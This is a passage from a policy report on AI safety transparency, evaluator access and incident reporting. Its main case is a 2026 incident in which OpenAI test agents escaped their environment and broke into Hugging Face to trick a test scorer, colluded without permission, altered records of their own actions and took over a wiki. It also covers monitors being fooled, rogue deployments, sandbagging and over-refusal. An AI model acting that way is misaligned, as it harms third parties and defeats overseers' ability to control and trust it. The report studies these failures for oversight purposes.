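| OpenAI | 7th | C+ | C (2.28) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 5th | C | C (2.01) | B- |
| Meta | 9th | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba | 10th | D- | D- (0.87) | D |
| xAI | Joint last | D | F (0.65) | D |
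| DeepSeek | 8th | D | F (0.47) | D- |
| Mistral | 11th | Not scored | F (0.33) | D- |

Among the companies that both indices cover, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rank highest, and xAI and Mistral rank near the bottom. Their results differ most for DeepSeek, which ranks above Meta for transparency but gets a failing grade for safety. DeepSeek publishes its model weights and can earn points for technical disclosures that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

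IBM had the highest transparency score, 95 out of 100. The Future of Life Institute concentrates on companies with the most capable models, so it doesn't grade IBM. A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, because a developer could in principle disclose alarming test results, release the model anyway and still earn the points.

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall overstates the decline, partly because four companies entered the index for the first time and averaged only 21.5 points. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. The researchers also changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent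 of the companies contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, which are large drops even for a stricter test.

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions of the Safety Index got a lower grade this summer, and only Meta got a higher one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The panel did criticise the four leading American developers for weakening their promises to pause. But the institute had also added indicators on military use and safety incidents, so the two editions aren't strictly comparable.

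The institute's own views also influence what it rewards. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both indices, like the scoring of the 2023 White House pledges, depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

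### Models used only inside a company

A developer's staff may use a new model for weeks or months to write code and run experiments before the company publishes a system card for it. During that time, the model may have access to the company's most sensitive systems and may lack the safeguards planned for the public version. If the company never releases the model, it may never publish a card.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work on its model only after staff across the company had begun using it. The results could still inform the decision to release the model, but not the earlier decision to deploy it internally. Another company said its requirements for internal use were formal but less strict than those for release.

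OpenAI wrote that once a model is highly capable at hacking, a tendency to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research becomes more dangerous, because the model might succeed. The company uses another AI model to monitor its internal coding agents and has published a description of the system. The description is useful, but it covers the monitoring in general, and outsiders can't learn from it which unreleased models are in use or what those models can do.

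Anthropic's Risk Reports and the summaries that large developers must send to California fill some of the gap. The public learned of the danger posed by an unreleased OpenAI model from an incident in which the model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Companies could narrow the gap by publishing a short notice within, say, 30 days of giving a much stronger model to most of their staff. The notice would state which dangerous-capability tests they had completed, whether the model had crossed a threshold, and what monitoring was in place. It would also reveal to competitors that a stronger model existed, which is a real drawback. A company that couldn't accept this could send the notice to a government institute or an outside evaluator instead, though the public would then have to rely on the recipient to warn of any danger.

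### Attackers, competitors and publicity

Some details should stay private. A card that reproduced a successful jailbreak or a corrected laboratory protocol would help the people that safeguards are meant to stop. Criminals may learn which model is worth trying even from an overall result, although they could soon find that out themselves after a public release. Readers mostly need much less sensitive information, such as the number of attempts, the success rate, whether safeguards were switched on, and which version was tested. Where the full findings are too dangerous to publish, a company can give them to government testers and publish a summary. OpenAI says the American and British institutes prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

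Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include about outside tests. When a result is missing, readers can't tell whether publishing it would have helped an attacker or only delayed a launch. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem by stating publicly whether the company's cuts affected their conclusions, as METR has done for some of its work with OpenAI.

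The worry about competitors is most persuasive for training methods and data. Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose these. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its data. IBM's 95 points show that a business can disclose far more than most do, but IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and probably has less to lose. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ranked in the middle, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. These are weak reasons to withhold safety results, which reveal far less about how to build a model than its training methods would.

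Companies can also use cards as publicity. One of the institute's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing", or presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The assessment of Mythos Preview warned about hacking, but it also advertised a remarkable product. A company can choose flattering tests, put bad results deep in a long document, or describe a weak experiment as reassuring.

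Readers can ask for results that would be awkward to fake or omit. The most useful are tests that the company announced before running them, the same tests repeated across models, and findings that an outside body may publish itself. These checks work much better on numbers than on descriptions, so a short report that includes methods, sample sizes and failures is more useful than a long one that doesn't. Including them should also take little extra work, because a company that has run its tests properly already has the figures.

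## Testing by outside evaluators

Companies have the final say over their system cards, so readers need someone else to check the most important claims. An outside evaluator can do this only if the company lets it examine the right models and publish its findings. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to an unusually thorough check, in which METR tested their most capable internal models. METR published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

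### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR studied whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. An agent is a model that works through a task largely on its own, using tools such as a web browser. METR was chiefly concerned with rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked what harm the agents could do (means), why they might try (motive), and whether they could get away with it (opportunity), according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary.

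The companies let METR read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act. The companies also shared private information, including how their staff used agents and some incidents they had not made public.

To test what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or looking for security flaws. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

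On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR relied mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks of how often models misbehave.

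The evidence on opportunity depended most on access. METR used technical details of the models' architecture to establish that the best models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of noticing a complicated plot. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because those models do their thinking in writing.

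METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A system card could not easily have supported this conclusion, because the conclusion concerns several companies' models, monitoring and ability to respond, rather than the behaviour of a single product. METR argues that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for this kind of risk than tests tied to each release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans for such a programme, to judge whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

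METR's report covers only February and March 2026, so its findings were about two months old when METR published them, and METR expected the situation to change quickly. The report doesn't assess whether criminals could use the models to build weapons. Its case for monitoring relies partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also treated the absence of certain kinds of evidence as informative, which is reasonable only if the companies would have noticed such evidence and shared it.

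METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but readers could not examine all the evidence behind them.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund both. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, before it took its present name. That autumn the two bodies tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on both. They chose tests of hacking, biology and software development, and cautioned that their time was limited.

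The clearest evidence that outside testing has an effect comes from ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that could operate a computer for its user. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in it. CAISI combined them with an attack on the AI model itself and was able to take over the agent's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the product's safeguards against biological misuse. Also in September, Anthropic said it had restructured its own safeguards because of a jailbreak that government testers found.

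In all of these cases, the testers found a specific fault that the company could easily fix. The cases are weaker evidence of what would happen if testers found a danger that nobody could fix before launch. Neither institute can block a release under these agreements, and both keep some of their findings private.

Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that a nonprofit could never obtain. They don't need the developer's money, but they do depend on politicians. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and shifted its mission toward innovation and national security. A company that relies entirely on government testing may find that a new government wants different tests or no tests at all.

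### When rivals tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings in August.

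Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

The exercise was cheap because each company paid its own staff to run tests it already had. Few outsiders know as much about testing these systems as a rival developer does. But each company had a commercial reason to find fault with the other's products, and also a reason to soften its criticism, since the other was about to publish too. Each also knew its own models better than its rival's, which made exact comparisons unfair. The models were already on the market, so the results could not have delayed their release.

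### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. A model may do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model alone. And models may behave differently if they detect that they're being tested. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by AI models, adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

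Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

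This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. For one of those reviews, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That was enough for METR to find claims that Anthropic had not adequately supported, but a reviewer who depends on such answers still needs to know what to ask.

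Even with limited access, METR could see that Anthropic was less sure of its August estimate than the public version suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI had more than doubled the speed of its research. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR studied the subject again that autumn, with deeper access. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about double speed on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate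 worry in a report about how to do AI research faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected important findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A table like that can't replace the evidence. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that informed people could disagree about. It also isn't clear whether METR influenced Anthropic's decision five days later to declare its research threshold met, since the company had already begun to revise its position.

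OpenAI announced four narrower projects in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at the company for four months. They are studying whether training encourages models to undermine the company's controls, whether tests can bring such behaviour out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
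- **Transluce**, a research group that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks on site. It is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It may set its own priorities within the agreed access.
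- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the conditions of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement.

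The right has already proved useful. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite answer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Judging by the published terms, he seems right about the promise, though OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase.

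Deeper access also makes the evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has increased its spending on security. Companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

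The table compares the main arrangements. None gives the evaluator the right to stop a release.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Time | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's donors, while companies supply access | METR | Covers February and March 2026 | METR, but companies approve the use of private evidence |
| British and American institutes | Taxpayers | The institutes, within voluntary agreements | A limited period, often before release | Institutes and companies, though some findings stay private |
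| OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Each company pays its own staff | The company doing the testing | A few weeks | Each company |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Donors for METR, Anthropic for Accenture | Details still unsettled | Ongoing | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

### Who should pay the examiner

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. This is much easier when a developer publishes the weights, because METR needs permission to assess closed models.

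Anthropic and its other main evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, about forty times the roughly $5 million that METR said each of its main programmes could use in 2026. Accenture could therefore supply far more people than a small nonprofit can.

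But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. A month later, it wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive losing this contract, but the people doing the evaluations might lose their jobs.

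An evaluator that refuses fees can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

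METR's record partly answers the first charge, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and drawn attention to its redactions. This shows that METR will report unwelcome findings of moderate importance. Nobody knows what it would do with a finding that could end its access, or what Anthropic would do next. Gyges is right about authority, but the point applies to every other arrangement in the table, and only a law could settle it. Amodei now proposes that legislation cover embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's forthcoming proposal is meant to explain how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

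Another option is an industry standards body, which could require the same tests of every member. Evaluators now use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has complained. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026, and it was still under discussion in September. There were still no common rules in November, when OpenAI set its own terms for four evaluators while METR was working under different terms at Anthropic.

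The companies would be paying for their own examiner, which creates a conflict of interest. Pooling their money would reduce it, since no single company could punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract. But the companies could still keep standards low together if they controlled the body's budget or appointed its leaders.

Banking, which Anthropic cites as a model for embedded evaluators, suggests that the source of the money matters less than who controls it. American national banks pay fees that fund the agency supervising them, and the largest have its examiners on site, but the banks can't decide how strict those examiners are. The system worked worse when a bank could choose its supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also relied on fees and had a reputation for leniency, and Congress abolished that office after the financial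 crisis. An AI standards body could take companies' money and stay independent of them if the fees were compulsory for members, someone else assigned the evaluators, and no company could switch to a more lenient one.

### Why a score may understate what a model can do

A test result is a lower limit on a model's ability, because it shows what the model did with a certain amount of help, and someone else may get the model to do more. Elicitation is what testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

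The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. But an attacker may need only one success, and if the attempts are independent, trying ten times gives a 65 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

A model's performance also depends on the software around it, which may let it run programs, keep notes or check its own work. Solaiman points out that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Safeguards can also lower a score. A model that refuses to answer questions about dangerous biology may still be able to answer them, and will do so for anyone who finds a jailbreak. A model may also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

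Rare misbehaviour is even harder to measure. If testers see none in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A company whose agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day might then have 500 incidents a day. Even this estimate assumes the agents behave the same way at work as in tests.

Scores can also be too high. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, so evaluators need to review what a model did as well as count its successes.

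### What a promise to test should specify

A company that promises to have independent experts test its most advanced models could keep that promise with one afternoon's work. A useful commitment therefore has to specify four things in advance.

The company should define which models its testing commitment covers, so that it can't later decide a model isn't important enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A better rule would cover any model that outscores the last one tested by a stated margin on agreed benchmarks, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

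Outside evaluators should first test a model before the company's staff use it widely, because it can be dangerous months before release. Evaluators should test it again before release and after any major change to its training, tools or safeguards. They also need a minimum testing period that the company can't shorten when a rival announces a launch.

The promise should also set a minimum effort for elicitation. For dangerous abilities, the minimum should include a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, good tools, many attempts, and enough computing time to use them. The evaluator should be able to state publicly whether the effort was adequate. Without a stated minimum, a company may skip even basic techniques, as Anthropic did in its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

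The step companies most often omit is saying what they will do after a bad result. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if a model can complete at least half of a set of 50 dangerous tasks, and the model completes 22. That is 44 percent, which is below the threshold, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 58 percent. Without a rule for unclear results, a company under pressure to launch will be tempted to treat this as a pass. It could instead promise to add the safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval reaches 50 percent, and to withhold the model from wide use until they are in place. If its leaders want to override the rule, they should have to publish their reasons and let the evaluator respond on the same day.

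## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and voluntary incident reporting

Even good testing misses things, so safety also depends on what a company does after something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, published a technical report and let outside researchers study the records, although no American law required it to. This is the best-documented case of voluntary incident reporting in AI, but it is a mixed one because OpenAI had missed several warnings and Hugging Face told the public first.

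### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

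OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems. The table shows what OpenAI's staff had seen by then, according to its technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the messages or their significance |
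| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which they traced to a test of hacking ability | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed some flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had taken from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face |

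OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It already had protocols for AI safety incidents and had said it was improving them, in a survey answer that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even with those protocols, the May observation evidently didn't reach the people who needed it in July.

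OpenAI quickly reported a software flaw that the agents had exploited. It told the supplier of the compromised software on 6 July, a day after its own staff found the damage. Security teams have long-established customs for reporting software flaws, but they had no comparable custom for reporting that supposedly isolated agents were working together, which turned out to be the more important discovery.

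### Five weeks of disclosures

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, one day after discovering it. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the event unprecedented, named one of the models, and explained that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings in May, June and early July. Executives at other AI companies demanded more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date.

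On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the second model, which it had described as "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also said the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Early in August its staff told a security conference that the relevant activity had begun in May. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, and outside investigators published a separate one the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own account, from July, contained more technical evidence.

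Five weeks is a reasonable time for an investigation this complicated, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that it missed warnings. But it had little choice about admitting responsibility. By 20 July Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI system in its records and would probably have identified the company soon. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do about an incident that nobody else could discover.

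In a second, less flattering case in 2026, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and filled it with roughly 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* reported that the company said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, and OpenAI disclosed six more incidents eleven days later.

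Those disclosures covered only a small part of what the industry was looking into. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be trivial, but a company that spent half an hour on each of 20,000 incidents would need five or six people working for a year. A promise to report "incidents" therefore means little unless the company also says how serious an event must be to count.

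### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

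The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.

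OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether the redactions mattered. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they had marked. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the rest.

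The investigators planned a single two-day visit and started with about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then took 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message traffic. Other investigators should copy this check, because an outsider who reads only the files a company has chosen can't tell how much is missing.

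Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test's answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce these. Better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents that already have the answers. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions, although the investigators saw only small trials of this.

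### What the investigation left out

The agreement excluded most questions about OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators did not assess its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its internal investigation, or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The events of May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems fell outside the agreed dates.

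Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organizational failures. OpenAI has since described some of those failures in a report. The investigators didn't see the report before publication or check its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's word on why nobody acted on the May warning and whether the repairs are adequate.

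The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from allowing similar investigations. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. It was honest of them to disclose this. It also shows a drawback of voluntary access, since the next investigation depends on a company's goodwill.

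Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the three investigators could read only a fraction of them in six days. They had AI agents search the material, summarise it and pick out passages to inspect. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may make the behaviour look more reasonable, or more impressive, than it was.

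The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Using another developer's model would have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. Findings based on counting messages or tracing them to their authors are easier to verify than descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

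### What OpenAI changed, and what it costs

OpenAI is rewriting its rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. OpenAI did not monitor models' written reasoning during the tests in this incident. It has now extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

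For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most useful of the changes, because anyone who wants to continue after a serious alert now has to justify it. In June, the people on call traced an alert to its source but saw no need to stop.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour. A better test would be to have outsiders invent new kinds of misbehaviour and see how many the system catches.

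OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. If that share were 40 percent, for example, OpenAI's total computing would increase by 8 percent. This is a substantial expense, but one company can bear it without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

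### Why California required no report

A state official, Jonathan Snow, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The break-in hurt nobody, so it fell outside the law's narrow category for loss of control. The other possible category, deception of the developer, excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents' tampering with their records was an unwanted side effect, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception meant a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials evidently didn't think the event qualified.

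Even a mandatory report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. The state's Attorney General has opened an investigation, which could cover the questions that METR and Redwood had to leave out. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, have since called for strengthening SB 53.

### What the EU notification did

OpenAI also notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. The notification triggered neither an independent investigation nor a duty to share the lessons with other developers.

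The AI Act may not have required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released, so OpenAI could argue that the duty didn't apply. That argument might not cover the whole incident, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol has been on sale.

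The wiki case exposed another gap in incident reporting. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Agents that fill an abandoned website with messages may cause neither. OpenAI reported the wiki incident, but the European Commission wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

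American rules may be getting stricter. In October the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The mandate's legal basis is unclear.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief on incident reporting is written for policymakers, but companies could follow much of it without them. The table splits each recommendation into a part companies could adopt now and a part that needs public authority.

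| Recommendation | What companies could do now | What needs a law or a government |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | Report them to a government institute and to other developers | Make the reports compulsory |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Apply the same reporting rule to every model, released or not | Bind companies that would rather not |
| Investigate serious events independently | Agree terms with investigators before anything happens | Let investigators set their own scope and demand records |
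| Make agents easier to trace | Label agents' traffic and link it to internal records | Set a common standard |
| Preserve data | Keep complete, timed records for a fixed period | Set a minimum and penalise destruction |
| Pilot safe harbours | Promise not to punish staff or outside researchers | Protect companies that report from some penalties |
| Fix failures and share the lessons | Publish a dated repair plan and let an outsider check it | Follow up and require companies to share |

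Companies could adopt four of these almost completely on their own: covering internal models, tracing agents, preserving data and publishing repair plans. The Hugging Face case shows why tracing agents and preserving data would help. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were, and the answer came four days later. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, and most of the transcripts were missing some activity. Better records would have made the investigators' work faster and their conclusions firmer.

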